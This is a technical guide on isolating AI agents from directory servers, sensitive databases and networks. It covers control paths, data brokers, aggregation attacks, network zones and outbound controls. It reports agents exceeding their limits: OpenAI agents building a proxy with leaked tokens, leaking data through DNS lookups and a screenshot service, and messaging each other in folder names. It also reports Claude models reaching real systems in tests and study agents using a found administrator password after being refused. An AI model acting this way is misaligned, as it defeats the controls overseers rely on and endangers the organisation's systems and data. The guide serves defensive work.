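The starting set contains the domain controller and the synchronisation server, because both can alter credentials. The first round adds the backup server and the device-management server. The second adds the pipeline, because it can publish a package that the device-management server will install on the domain controller. The third adds the repository, and the fourth adds the coding agent. The fifth adds nothing, which leaves seven of the eight systems in the set, all except the expenses application.

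The agent could reach the domain controller by going from the repository to the pipeline and then through the device-management server. A stranger who hijacked the agent through a bug report could use this route by having the agent change the build instructions.

The permission to remove is the pipeline's right to publish packages through the device-management server. Suppose the team added it two years ago to distribute a small desktop program. Without that permission, the procedure stops after adding the backup and device-management servers, and the set shrinks from seven members to four. The agent can still write code, and the pipeline can still install the expenses application. A person can publish the desktop program, or a second pipeline can publish it from a repository that no agent can change.

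Cutting the route elsewhere would work less well. If the company stopped the device-management server from installing software on the domain controller, the route would still run through the synchronisation and backup servers. Taking away the agent's right to merge changes would break the route, but it would also make the agent much less useful. Requiring a person to review each merge would keep the agent useful, but the directory's safety would then depend on reviewers noticing one bad line in a build file.

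The team also has to delete any device-management password or key stored in the pipeline. Otherwise an agent could still reach the device-management system with a leftover credential, like the token at PocketOS.

### Read access to the directory

An agent that can only read the directory cannot reset a password or create an account. Microsoft thinks it could be acceptable, for example, to let an agent that draws organisation charts read every profile in the company. TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* sorts directory roles into three tiers and puts read-only privileges in the lowest.

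The Australian Signals Directorate is more worried, and attributes part of Active Directory's weakness to every user being able to read enough to find and exploit its flaws. It warns that intruders sometimes come to understand a directory better than its owners do. A listing shows which groups have power, who belongs to them, and which accounts run services. An attacker's agent can guess the passwords of those service accounts offline, and an attacker can use the listing to trace control paths from whatever account he already has. A listing may also help an agent that oversteps after being blocked, because it shows which other accounts might be able to do the job.

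Some of the data users can read contains credentials. Windows once let administrators distribute passwords in encrypted files that every user in the domain could open. The decryption key became public around 2012. Microsoft's 2014 patch stopped administrators from creating more of these files but left the existing ones in place, and many organisations have never deleted them.

Organisations should therefore treat permission to read password hashes, private keys, vault contents or domain controller backups as control, and include it in the procedure above even if the permission has "read" in its name. Permission to read only names, groups and settings doesn't give control, but it makes the next step of an attack easier.

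For the second kind, a filtered copy is often enough. An organisation chart needs names, job titles, departments and managers. A nightly export to a separate database can supply these and leave out group memberships, service accounts and administrators' accounts. This works if yesterday's information will do and the task doesn't involve permissions. An agent that must know whether a former employee's account is still active needs a current answer, which a broker can give without exposing anything else. An agent that audits permissions needs nearly everything a filter would remove, so whether to allow it depends on whether agents should do identity administration at all.

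A filtered copy of the directory gives no protection if the agent also has an ordinary Active Directory account, because any ordinary account can query the original. The agent's account should be outside Active Directory, and the agent should have no network route to a domain controller.

### Whether the set is too large

Administrators may object, with some reason, that this procedure will take in half the company's systems. SpecterOps says that many systems can often run code on Tier 0 machines, and that classifying them usually takes some effort. In *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security*, Robbins goes further and calls it practically impossible to close every avenue of attack in a company network. He helped create BloodHound and works for SpecterOps, so he has a commercial interest in large maps of attack paths, but he has no such interest in admitting that nobody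 can close all those paths.

Microsoft says that a relatively small number of identities hold power over most business assets. That can be true even if a great many other accounts have some route to those identities. Careful review removes a few candidates. When Knudsen and colleagues went through the Active Directory groups on Microsoft's list, they left out two, including one whose members can create policies but cannot apply them to anything. They kept several others that offer no known way to attack the directory, so review alone won't make the set small.

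The objection applies most strongly to giving every member of the set the same protection as a domain controller, with separate workstations and specially vetted administrators. Keeping agents out takes less work, because the organisation can trace what each agent controls and needs to break only the chains that reach the starting set. In the worked example, removing one permission took the agent, the repository and the pipeline out of the set. A real network will usually have several parallel routes, so an agent may still reach the starting set after one is removed.

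SpecterOps and Robbins both recommend working in phases. The first covers domain controllers, certificate authorities, AD FS, synchronisation servers, password vaults and the most powerful directory roles. An organisation can name these within days, and few agents have reason to touch them. The second covers whatever can run code on those systems, including device management and pipelines. Excluding agents from this second group means giving up some of the most useful work that patching and coding agents do. Weinert proposes letting agents assist with Tier 0 if a person also signs off. That could work while an organisation is still separating its pipelines, but it leaves a possible route to the directory open as long as the arrangement lasts.

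Listing the systems that no agent should reach does not block access to them. Microsoft warns that Entra grants every token request from an agent unless the organisation has set a policy that blocks it.

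## Choosing the data stores to withhold and what agents may see instead

Tracing control paths misses systems that need protection only because of the data they hold. In the worked example, the expenses application stayed outside the protected set because it controls nothing, yet it may hold every employee's bank details. An organisation therefore has to ask different questions about data stores.

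### Four questions about a data store

1. How much harm could one record do in the wrong hands? A home address matters little for most customers and a great deal for someone hiding from a violent ex-partner.
2. How many records can one query return? A web form that shows one customer at a time and a database account that can list them all lead to the same data, but an agent with the database account can take everything in one request.
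3. Can anyone undo disclosure or deletion? A good backup reverses a deletion. Nothing reverses a disclosure, although a bank can at least replace a card number.
4. Does the store also hold credentials? If it does, an agent that reads it may be able to open other systems.

In practice, the fourth question comes first. If the credentials in a store can open an identity system, the store belongs in the control-path procedure, and no agent should read it until someone has removed and replaced those credentials. For the remaining stores, the answers to the first two questions together show how large the worst leak could be. The answer to the third shows how much of the damage the organisation could repair, and therefore how much its limits must prevent.

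| Store | One record | One query | Undoing the damage | Credentials inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Diagnoses and treatment | Possibly every patient | Disclosure is permanent; a missing record can harm a patient before anyone restores it | Rarely |
| Payroll | Pay, bank account, tax number | The whole workforce | Account numbers can change; colleagues will remember the salaries | Rarely |
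| Customer database | From a delivery address to a passport scan | Every customer | Depends on the fields | Sometimes, in settings tables |
| Mailbox | Unpredictable | Years of correspondence | Disclosure is permanent | Often |
| Source code | Usually harmless | A whole project and its history | Developers usually have copies to restore from | Often |

Health records and payroll data are the clearest cases for withholding. Few agents need them, and those that do can usually work from a summary or a single record. A customer database is harder to withhold because support and sales agents are of little use without some of its data.

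Mailboxes deserve more caution than they usually get. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read an administrator's mailbox may be able to take over her accounts. Anyone can also send email to a mailbox, so attackers can easily use it for prompt injection. An agent that helps with correspondence can work from only the conversation its user has opened.

Agents need source code more than any other data store. Most of it can do little harm if it leaks, but the credentials developers leave in it can do a lot, as the key-vault theft showed. An organisation can remove these credentials, including those in the old versions that each repository keeps, and then let a coding agent read one repository at a time.

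### Copies that are easy to miss

Withholding a database achieves little if an agent can read a copy. Organisations often build search indexes for agents. An index stores passages from documents, and the software gives the model the ones that best match a question. Unless the builder also copies the original permissions, anyone who can ask the agent a question can get passages from a personnel file. Microsoft's *Define Isolation Requirements for Agent Infrastructure* recommends separating these indexes so that one agent can't reach another's data, and giving agents' data stores their own storage accounts, encryption keys and access controls.

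Conversation logs can hold another copy of the sensitive data. When an agent looks up a patient, the result enters the conversation, and the log may keep it for years where developers or an outside supplier can read it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather users' prompts, company documents and API keys in one place. It also recommends thorough logging, so an organisation still needs logs, but it can note which record the agent opened and leave out the contents.

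Analysts' extracts and backups are older problems. A nightly job may copy customer orders into a reporting database where half the company has accounts, and a backup contains every record without the live system's restrictions. Staff can trace these copies much as they trace control paths, by listing every job and person that reads the store and checking where each one writes.

### No access, and synthetic or masked records

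Giving an agent no access to a data store is the strictest arrangement. It stops a hijacked or overstepping agent from reading or changing the store, unless a forgotten copy or leftover credential provides another route. It also fails when employees, tired of an agent that can't help them, paste the records into the conversation themselves. An organisation that withholds a store should therefore offer a substitute that supports the work people still need to do.

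For building and testing software, that substitute can be synthetic data, which a program generates to match the structure and general patterns of the real records. An agent can delete or publish synthetic customer records without hurting anyone. But if the generator follows the original data too closely, it may reproduce the records of unusual real people, such as the only 97-year-old in a district. Synthetic data also doesn't protect the real records if the test system contains a credential for the real system.

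Masked data consists of real records with names, account numbers and similar fields removed or replaced. Masking stops an agent from reading those fields, but the remaining ones may still identify people. Suppose a file keeps each customer's date of birth, sex and postal district, and a typical district has 2,000 customers. Seventy years of birth dates and two sexes give about 51,100 combinations. If customers were spread evenly across these, the chance that no other customer in the district shared a given customer's combination would be (1 − 1/51,100)<sup>1,999</sup>, or about 96%. A neighbour who knew a customer's date of birth could therefore probably find that customer's record.

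Keeping only the year of birth leaves 140 combinations, with about 14 customers in each. Security researchers call this approach k-anonymity, which requires every combination to match at least k people. It doesn't protect free text, because a support note that mentions "your daughter's wheelchair" can identify a family even if the name field is removed.

### Aggregates, and many small queries that add up

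An agent that plans budgets needs totals and averages, and a service can supply these without showing any individual record. Such a service usually refuses queries about groups below a minimum size. Suppose the minimum is 10 people and a department has 12 employees. The agent asks for the department's total pay and gets £540,000. It then asks for the total pay of everyone in the department who joined before March, a group of 11, and gets £492,000. Both groups meet the minimum, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals that the one person who joined later is paid £48,000.

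A person could do the same subtraction, but agents make it easy. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind on six systems that answer questions by querying databases. In one version, the attacker asked a series of harmless-looking questions. In the other, the attacker gave the agent a single goal, and the agent worked out which permitted queries would reconstruct the protected records. They made 25 attempts of each type on each system.

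On four open-source agents, the first version of the attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts and the second in 20% to 40%. Two commercial services did better, with attacks succeeding once in 50 attempts on Databricks and six times on BigQuery. Replacing the model in one open-source agent cut the second version's success rate from 40% to between 4% and 8%, so the choice of model matters, but no model stopped the attacks entirely. Any unauthorised effect counted as a success, which is a low bar, and 25 attempts are too few for precise rates.

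Wang and colleagues conclude that a system has to track what an agent has learned over a whole session, because each query can be harmless on its own. Tracking a single session is not enough if an attacker can start another one. The system should count the distinct records retrieved rather than the queries, since one query can return a million records. It should keep this count by agent, by the person the agent works for and by store, over days or weeks.

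Counting records isn't enough for aggregates, because each answer draws on many people. Differential privacy adds a small random error to each answer, large enough to hide whether any one person is in the data. Someone who asks the same question often enough can average the errors away, so the system also keeps a privacy budget and stops answering when it runs out. This works well for trends across thousands of people but badly for a department of 12, because an error large enough to hide one salary makes the total nearly useless.

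Few organisations seem to have solved the accumulation problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

### One record for one open case

A support agent can't answer a customer with an average. It needs that customer's record, and a broker can supply it without giving the agent an account on the database:

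1. A customer signs in and asks for help. The case system opens a case and links it to her account.
2. The agent sends the broker the case number. It can't ask for a customer by name or number.
3. The broker checks that the case is open and belongs to this agent.
4. The broker finds the linked customer and fetches only the fields that this kind of case needs, such as the last three orders for a late delivery.
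5. It adds the record to the agent's daily count and refuses further requests once the count reaches the limit.

This prevents a hijacked agent from browsing customer records. If one customer's message tells the agent to look up another customer, the agent has no request it can use to do so. The arrangement fails if the agent can open cases itself and choose which customers to link to them, or if the broker checks only once. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support-ticket agent that keeps relying on earlier authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and, because of poor segmentation, reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

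Suppose a company with 2,000,000 customers has a support agent that handles about 400 cases a day. The company sets the broker's limit at 500 records. An attacker defeats the check on open cases, and staff notice after three days.

| Arrangement | Customers exposed | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Full read access to the database | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| Broker with a limit of 500 a day, misuse found after 3 days | 1,500 | 0.075% |
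| The same limit, misuse found after 60 days | 30,000 | 1.5% |
| Twenty agents with a limit of 500 each, misuse found after 3 days | 30,000 | 1.5% |

The largest possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days and the number of separate limits. The third row is realistic, since OpenAI took about two months to find its agent's intrusion at the Medicare portal. A company can easily make the mistake in the fourth row when it adds agents to cope with demand. A single limit shared by all the agents would prevent it.

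The limit doesn't protect any particular person. An attacker who can choose which 1,500 customers' records he sees will choose the ones he cares about, so the company might keep the records of people at special risk out of the broker. A manager will also have to raise the limit on busy days, such as when a product recall brings 5,000 cases. She should first check that the cases are genuine, because an attacker could create many false ones to get the limit raised. These measures don't help if the attacker steals the broker's database credential, which can still open all 2,000,000 records.

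### Restricted views and read-only replicas

Some agents have to search many records, for example to find every order delayed by a storm. A database can give these agents a view, which is a stored query presented as if it were a table. The view can leave out columns, such as card numbers, and rows, such as customers in other regions. An agent that can read only the view can't retrieve what it omits. The agent can still retrieve everything in the view at once, so if the view includes 300,000 customers' email addresses, the agent could leak all of them.

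Views also fail when users can infer hidden data from the data they see. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked, and can multiply the two to get the salary. Shared accounts cause another failure. A view may show each employee only her own region's customers, but if every request reaches the database through one service account, the database can't distinguish between employees. Wang and colleagues warn that such an account often has broader privileges than the person using the agent.

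A read-only replica is a copy that follows the original database and accepts no changes. It is the loosest of these substitutes because the agent can read everything in it. The agent can't use it to change or delete the original data, and a slow query on it can't hold up the live system. Agents can write very slow queries. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to pair every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A replica can't replace a backup, because it copies any deletion in the original within moments.

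| Substitute | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Reading and changing the store | Forgotten copies, leftover credentials, pasted records |
| Synthetic data | Harm to real people | A generator that reproduces real records |
| Masked data | Reading names and account numbers | Re-identification from the remaining fields |
| Aggregates | Reading individual records | Subtracting one permitted answer from another |
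| Broker for one open case | Browsing and bulk copying | False cases, limits that multiply, theft of the broker's credential |
| Restricted view | Reading omitted rows and columns | Inference, shared accounts, bulk copying of the rest |
| Read-only replica | Changes to the originals | Bulk copying of everything |

### Why the database has to enforce the limits

Agents that search databases usually write their own queries in SQL, the language most business databases use. A convenient safeguard would be to give the model a list of what each user may see and rely on it to write only permitted queries. Fei and Yang tested this on 53 databases. They gave each model a question, a job role and that role's permissions, and checked whether it wrote a permitted query or refused when it should.

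GPT-5 broke the policy on about 3% of questions in the easiest set and 18% in the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 5% to 13%, and the worst open-weight model reached 82%. Some models worked through the rules correctly but still wrote a forbidden query. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but even a 3% failure rate is too high for a payroll database that receives hundreds of questions a day.

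In some violations, the model answered with permitted columns when it should have refused, which gives the user a wrong answer but reveals nothing forbidden. A closer look at one of the three sets found that about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations were of this kind.

Fei and Yang also tried hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the models. This helped several of them, but GPT-5-mini's violations rose from 13% to 27% of questions. It guessed the names of real forbidden columns about twice as often as when it could see them listed as off limits. Hiding a column's name therefore doesn't protect its contents. The database has to reject the query, and Fei and Yang agree that enforcement belongs there.

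Refusal only works if the permissions are narrow enough. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs in the databases of an invented shop, such as freeing disk space or summarising support notes. They make a database tool, but they published their plan in advance and released their records. They used small models that run on a laptop, so the rates they found may not apply to the larger models most companies use.

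With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected rows in 0% to 15% of trials, depending on the database. In more than half of those cases, they destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the live data, often because the task told them to remove everything that wasn't on a list. Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table, had the lowest rate.

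Kaya and colleagues then gave the agents the restricted accounts that database makers recommend for applications. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these accounts could not delete whole tables, and they protected the backup copy well. But agents still destroyed original rows in 21 of 432 trials, as many as before, because application accounts are allowed to delete rows. With standard settings, 11 of the 21 cases began with an instruction to delete cancelled orders, hidden in a support note, and the restricted account made almost no difference to these. In 6 of the 36 restricted trials where the task was to free disk space, PostgreSQL blocked the agent from deleting or emptying a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table.

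An agent that only answers questions should have an account that can read a few views and change nothing. An agent that cancels orders can call a small fixed program that cancels one order at a time, so it needs no general permission to delete. The database should also stop any query that runs too long. Filters that look for dangerous commands before they reach the database can add some protection, because permission to delete one row usually allows deleting all of them. Kaya and colleagues' filter blocked some mass deletions that the restricted accounts allowed, but it failed to block reworded commands that they had listed themselves.

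They also put an administrator's password in a settings table. Agents found and used it in 24 of the 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, mostly after the database had refused a request. Most agents never saw the password, but one model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it did. This supports removing credentials from a data store before any agent can read that store.

The agents' own reports were not a reliable record of the damage. In at least a fifth of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns.

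### What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people in the EU, whether an employee or an agent handles it. Three of its articles directly affect what an agent may see.

Article 5 allows an organisation to collect personal data only for specified purposes and to process only what those purposes require. The organisation must keep the data secure and be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 25 requires it to build these principles into its systems. By default, a system should process only the data each purpose needs. This limit covers the amount of data, how long the organisation keeps it and who can access it. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk. Its examples include encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the ability to restore data after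 an incident and regular testing.

Under the GDPR, a company whose support agent needs one record per case would struggle to justify giving it 2,000,000, although the regulation sets no maximum number of records and doesn't forbid agents. Masked data is still covered if someone could link the records to people using information held elsewhere.

Regulators began applying these rules to agents in late 2025. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists papers from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 8 January 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) on 18 February, and Turkey's regulator on 12 March.

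The ICO enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO's paper warns that organisations may be tempted to define an agent's purposes too broadly or give it unfettered access to data. When an agent can do almost anything, an organisation may give it a purpose as broad as "assisting staff", which would justify access to almost all data. Mondaq's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* advises companies to set a specific purpose for each activity and apply least privilege to the data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations' existing obligations apply to agents and that a later code of practice will set clearer expectations.

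Spain's guidance, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), runs to 71 pages and covers agents in general, without ruling on any particular use. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* reports that the organisation using the agent remains responsible for compliance and for judging whether the effects on people are proportionate. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) says that adding an agent to an existing process will often change the processing enough that the organisation must assess its compliance again. A company that adds a support agent therefore can't assume that its old assessment of the customer database covers the agent.

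According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD's safeguards include separate compartments for an agent's memory, hard limits on its number of steps, human oversight and a "rule of 2". Meta published a rule of that name in 2025 that lets an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things in a session: read content from untrusted sources, access sensitive data or systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The support agent in the example does all three, since it reads customers' messages, opens their records and sends replies. Under Meta's rule, a person would have to supervise it, for instance by checking each reply before it goes out.

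## Separating agents from protected systems on the network and in the cloud

The control-path procedure and the four questions about data stores produce a list of protected systems. The organisation's next job is to arrange the network so that an agent cannot connect to any of them, whatever it has read or decided.

### Six zones and the traffic between them

A zone is a group of machines behind a firewall that drops every connection no rule permits. This design has six:

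- The agent zone runs the software that carries the conversation with the model. It holds no records beyond the current task and no credential for a protected system.
- The tool zone runs the agent's commands and code. Each task gets its own sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer that executes the actions a model wants to take.
- The broker zone holds one broker for each protected data store.
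- The application zone holds ordinary business software, such as the expenses application.
- The data zone holds payroll, health and customer records.
- Tier 0 holds the identity systems and whatever controls them.

Agents and tools need separate zones because a sandbox runs third-party code, such as downloaded packages. If that code takes over the sandbox, it shouldn't have access to the certificate that identifies the agent to the broker.

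| From | To | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff computers | Agent zone | Tasks for the agent |
| Agent zone | Tool zone | Commands for the current task |
| Agent zone | Broker zone | The brokers' fixed lists of requests |
| Agent zone | Outbound proxy | Requests to the model's supplier |
| Tool zone | Package mirror | Downloads only |
| Tool zone | Outbound proxy | Listed sites, if the task needs any |
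| Broker zone | Data zone | Fixed queries, each broker to its own store |
| Broker zone | Application zone | One interface on each named application |
| Staff computers | Application zone | Everyday use |
| Application zone | Data zone | Each application to its own database |
| Staff computers, application zone | Tier 0 | Sign-in |
| Administrators' dedicated workstations | Tier 0 | Administration |
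| Every zone | Log store | New entries only |
| Anything else | Anywhere | Refused |

In each row, the system on the left may open a connection to the system on the right and receive replies over it, but the system on the right can't open a connection back.

The separation in the table also depends on who manages the firewall and where the sandboxes run. Anyone who can edit the firewall's rules can remove the boundary, so the firewall's management belongs in Tier 0. The sandboxes need to run on different physical hosts from the domain controllers, because code that escapes a virtual machine can take over the hypervisor and every other virtual machine on that host.

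### One allowed request and one refused

Take the support agent that needs a customer's last three orders:

1. The agent looks up the broker's network address. The agent zone has its own name resolver, the service that turns names into addresses, and this one lists only the systems that agents may contact.
2. The agent connects to the broker and presents its certificate. The firewall has a row for this connection and passes it.
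3. The broker makes its usual checks on the case.
4. The broker opens its own connection to the customer database, which the firewall also permits, and fetches the orders.
5. The orders return to the agent over the connection it opened.

Suppose a customer's message contains a malicious instruction to copy the payroll, and the agent follows it. The agent looks up the payroll server's address, but the resolver has no entry for it. If the agent has found the address in an old configuration file, it can try to connect anyway, but the firewall has no matching row, so it drops and logs the first packet. A connection from the sandbox fails in the same way, and the broker offers no payroll request. Even a valid database password wouldn't help, because the connection never reaches the database.

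No legitimate task requires an agent to connect to the payroll server, so a single refused packet from an agent to that server justifies alerting someone. An agent that tries to reach the server after its task is blocked would trigger the same alert.

An attacker's agent usually starts somewhere else, such as a clerk's laptop. The rules in the table block it from connecting directly to the payroll database, but it can still use any application the clerk can use. It can also reach a domain controller, because the laptop needs that connection. The directory's own defences have to stop attacks on the domain controller, starting with service-account passwords too long to guess.

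### Why a domain machine cannot avoid the domain controller

A computer in a Windows domain has its own account in the directory, as users do. To sign someone in, it contacts a domain controller using Kerberos, whose tickets an attacker can try to crack offline. It also queries the directory and downloads Group Policy from the controller, and often uses the controller to look up names. Administrators can't block this traffic without breaking sign-in for anyone whose credentials the machine hasn't cached, but allowing it gives the agent's machine a permanent connection to one of the most sensitive servers in the company.

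Filtering by port, the number that marks which service a connection is for, helps only a little. Some of the ports that domain machines need also carry remote administration and replication requests, so the directory's permissions have to block the dangerous requests and allow the harmless ones. Running the agent without a user account doesn't solve this either, because a program with administrative rights on the machine can use the machine's own account, which can read much of the directory and request service tickets.

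| Way out | Cost | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine outside any domain | No Group Policy or Windows single sign-on; staff need other management tools | Leftover credentials, and whatever the broker permits |
| Separate directory for agents | More domain controllers to patch, back up and monitor | Trusts, reused administrator passwords, shared hypervisors |
| Separate cloud tenant | Duplicate policies, accounts and often licences | Guest accounts, and applications with permissions in both tenants |
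| Federated workload identity | Works only with systems that accept its tokens | Control of the token issuer, or a rule that matches too many workloads |

Keeping the machine out of the domain is the easiest option for most agents. A coding or support agent can run on a Linux machine that has never had a domain account, and the firewall can then block every route to the domain controllers. The machine also needs a separate DNS resolver, since the company's usual one may run on a domain controller.

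A separate directory suits agents that operate Windows software requiring a domain. It has to be a separate forest, the outermost unit of Active Directory, because domains within one forest trust each other automatically. The agents can still damage their own directory, but the damage stays there as long as nobody adds a trust to the main one. There is a real risk that an administrator will add one, because it is an easy fix when users complain about having two passwords.

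A tenant is an organisation's own instance of a cloud directory such as Entra ID. A second tenant gives agents a separate directory without the company's staff and administrators. Employees who need to work with the agents often get guest accounts in the second tenant, and an administrator who uses one workstation for both tenants reconnects the two.

With federated workload identity, an agent doesn't need a stored password. The platform that runs the agent issues it a short-lived signed token naming the workload, and the agent exchanges this at the cloud identity provider for a token to one service. The exchange succeeds only if an administrator has written a rule accepting that issuer and workload. If the rule accepts any workload from the issuer, a test agent can obtain the production agent's access. The agent must also be able to reach the provider's token service, so federation complements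 network separation but can't replace it. It works well on a machine outside the domain, provided the systems the agent needs accept such tokens, which many old Windows applications don't.

A read-only domain controller accepts no changes and stores only chosen passwords, so an agent that took over the server would find few passwords there. This protection is partial, because the agent's machine could still query the directory and obtain service tickets through the server.

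Coding agents on developers' laptops are harder to separate from protected systems. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine on the laptop does little by itself, because the agent's traffic normally leaves through the laptop's connection and the company firewall can't distinguish it from the laptop's other traffic. The developer can instead run the agent in a remote sandbox outside the domain and connect to it from the laptop.

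### Cloud accounts, private endpoints and metadata services

In Amazon's cloud, an account contains servers, databases and the permissions over them. An identity in one account can do nothing in another unless someone grants it access, so a separate account for the agent makes a good boundary. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the subscription, but all the subscriptions in a tenant share a directory. Moving an agent to its own subscription separates it from the payroll database's resources but leaves it in the same directory as the payroll manager.

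No agent should run in the cloud account that administers a company's other accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of a company's cloud. How far such access extends depends on how the company has divided its accounts.

A private endpoint gives a cloud service, such as a managed database, an address inside the customer's own network. Microsoft recommends private endpoints for agents' connections, along with network rules and a list of approved outbound destinations. In the six-zone design, agents get a private endpoint to the broker and none to the data stores. Administrators also have to turn off each store's public address, since creating a private endpoint doesn't necessarily do so. Some endpoints connect to a whole service, not just the customer's own part of it. By default,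 one of Amazon's endpoints for its S3 file storage can reach any customer's storage, so a hijacked agent could copy files into an attacker's account without using the public internet.

The instance metadata service is easier to overlook. It provides a cloud virtual machine with information about itself, including a token for any identity attached to the machine. Any program on the machine can usually request that token, so an agent with a command line can too. Ordinary network rules between zones may not block the request, because the service responds from the host. Amazon offers a version that requires an extra request first, which stops an attacker who can only trick a server into fetching an address, but an agent with a command line can make the extra request itself.

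| Measure | Cost | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account or subscription | More accounts to configure, log and pay for | Roles that cross accounts; in Microsoft's cloud, the shared directory |
| Private endpoints | Usually a charge for each, and name records to maintain | Public addresses left open, endpoints that reach other customers' storage |
| No identity on the machine, or metadata service blocked | Some software must get its credentials another way | Keys in files, machines where someone forgot the block |

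The safest arrangement is to attach no identity to machines that run agents or tools. If a machine must have one, its permissions should cover only what every program on that machine may do.

### Outbound traffic, name lookups and package mirrors

An agent that can reach the internet can send out whatever it has read and receive new instructions. The sandboxes should therefore reach the internet only through a proxy that blocks any destination not on a list of approved sites.

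An allowlist of site names can still permit too much if a listed site hosts other people's programs, because agents can run a program there that acts as a second proxy with no allowlist. On 26 May, in a research run with controlled web access, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens to build a small application on the site, which fetched other web pages for them. They deployed it at 20:49 and were using it to send a Google search by 20:54.

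If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can apply stricter rules, such as allowing downloads from one project but refusing uploads. But it can then read every request, including any credentials, so it needs protection as strong as a data store's. Refusing uploads doesn't stop every leak, because a web address can carry data. In July, one OpenAI workload put a small program into a web address, had an outside screenshot service open it, and read the results from the screenshot.

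Microsoft's cloud customers share the same sign-in sites, so a proxy that allows those sites by name also allows sign-in to an attacker's tenant. Microsoft's tenant restrictions let a proxy mark requests so that the sign-in service accepts only approved tenants.

DNS lookups leave the network by a different route from web traffic. When a resolver can't answer a query about an outside name, it forwards the query towards a server chosen by the name's owner. Messages can therefore go out in queries and come back in responses.

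On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent used this route during a training run in which it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but the training environment's resolver could still reach the internet. The agent got a test answer from the chatbot through the resolver, then sent 18 more questions. OpenAI has since limited lookups to a list of approved names and added blocks at two independent layers. It says either layer would have prevented the access.

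Most agents' machines don't need to look up outside names. When a program uses a web proxy, the proxy can do the lookup, so the agent zone's DNS resolver can answer queries for a few internal names and forward nothing.

A package mirror is an internal store of software that developers and agents would otherwise download from public sites. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request is also a proxy, which gives agents a reason to attack it. OpenAI's mirror, Artifactory, became its agents' main way out in July. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, calling the agents' access to such a proxy "entirely unnecessary". That goes too far for agents that build software, but they can do without a mirror that fetches on demand. A separate job can download approved packages each night and copy them to a server with no internet connection.

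Agents should also be unable to write to the mirror. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make, the agents began leaving messages for one another in folder names.

Agents that browse the open web would not be useful if they were restricted to a short list of approved sites. An organisation can instead give them broad access through the proxy but no connection to any broker. A malicious page may still hijack such an agent, but the agent will have no customer records to leak.

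### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) states that one compromised workload or supporting service should not be enough to give access to the internet or another internal network. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. According to its incident report later that month, high-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries and removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran.

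A second layer helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose each layer fails on 2% of days. If the faults are unrelated, both fail together on 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of days, which is about one day in seven years, but if the same mistake disables both, the boundary is open about seven days a year. Both layers also have to cover the same route. On 20 September, the proxy worked but had no effect on name lookups. OpenAI had announced its aim a month earlier and was still putting the new controls in place.

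Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) followed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later reported four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because someone had left its internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

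Anthropic now runs security tests by default in a sandbox that can connect only to the model, and it stores the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs. In a hardening effort that began in April, before these cases came to light, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

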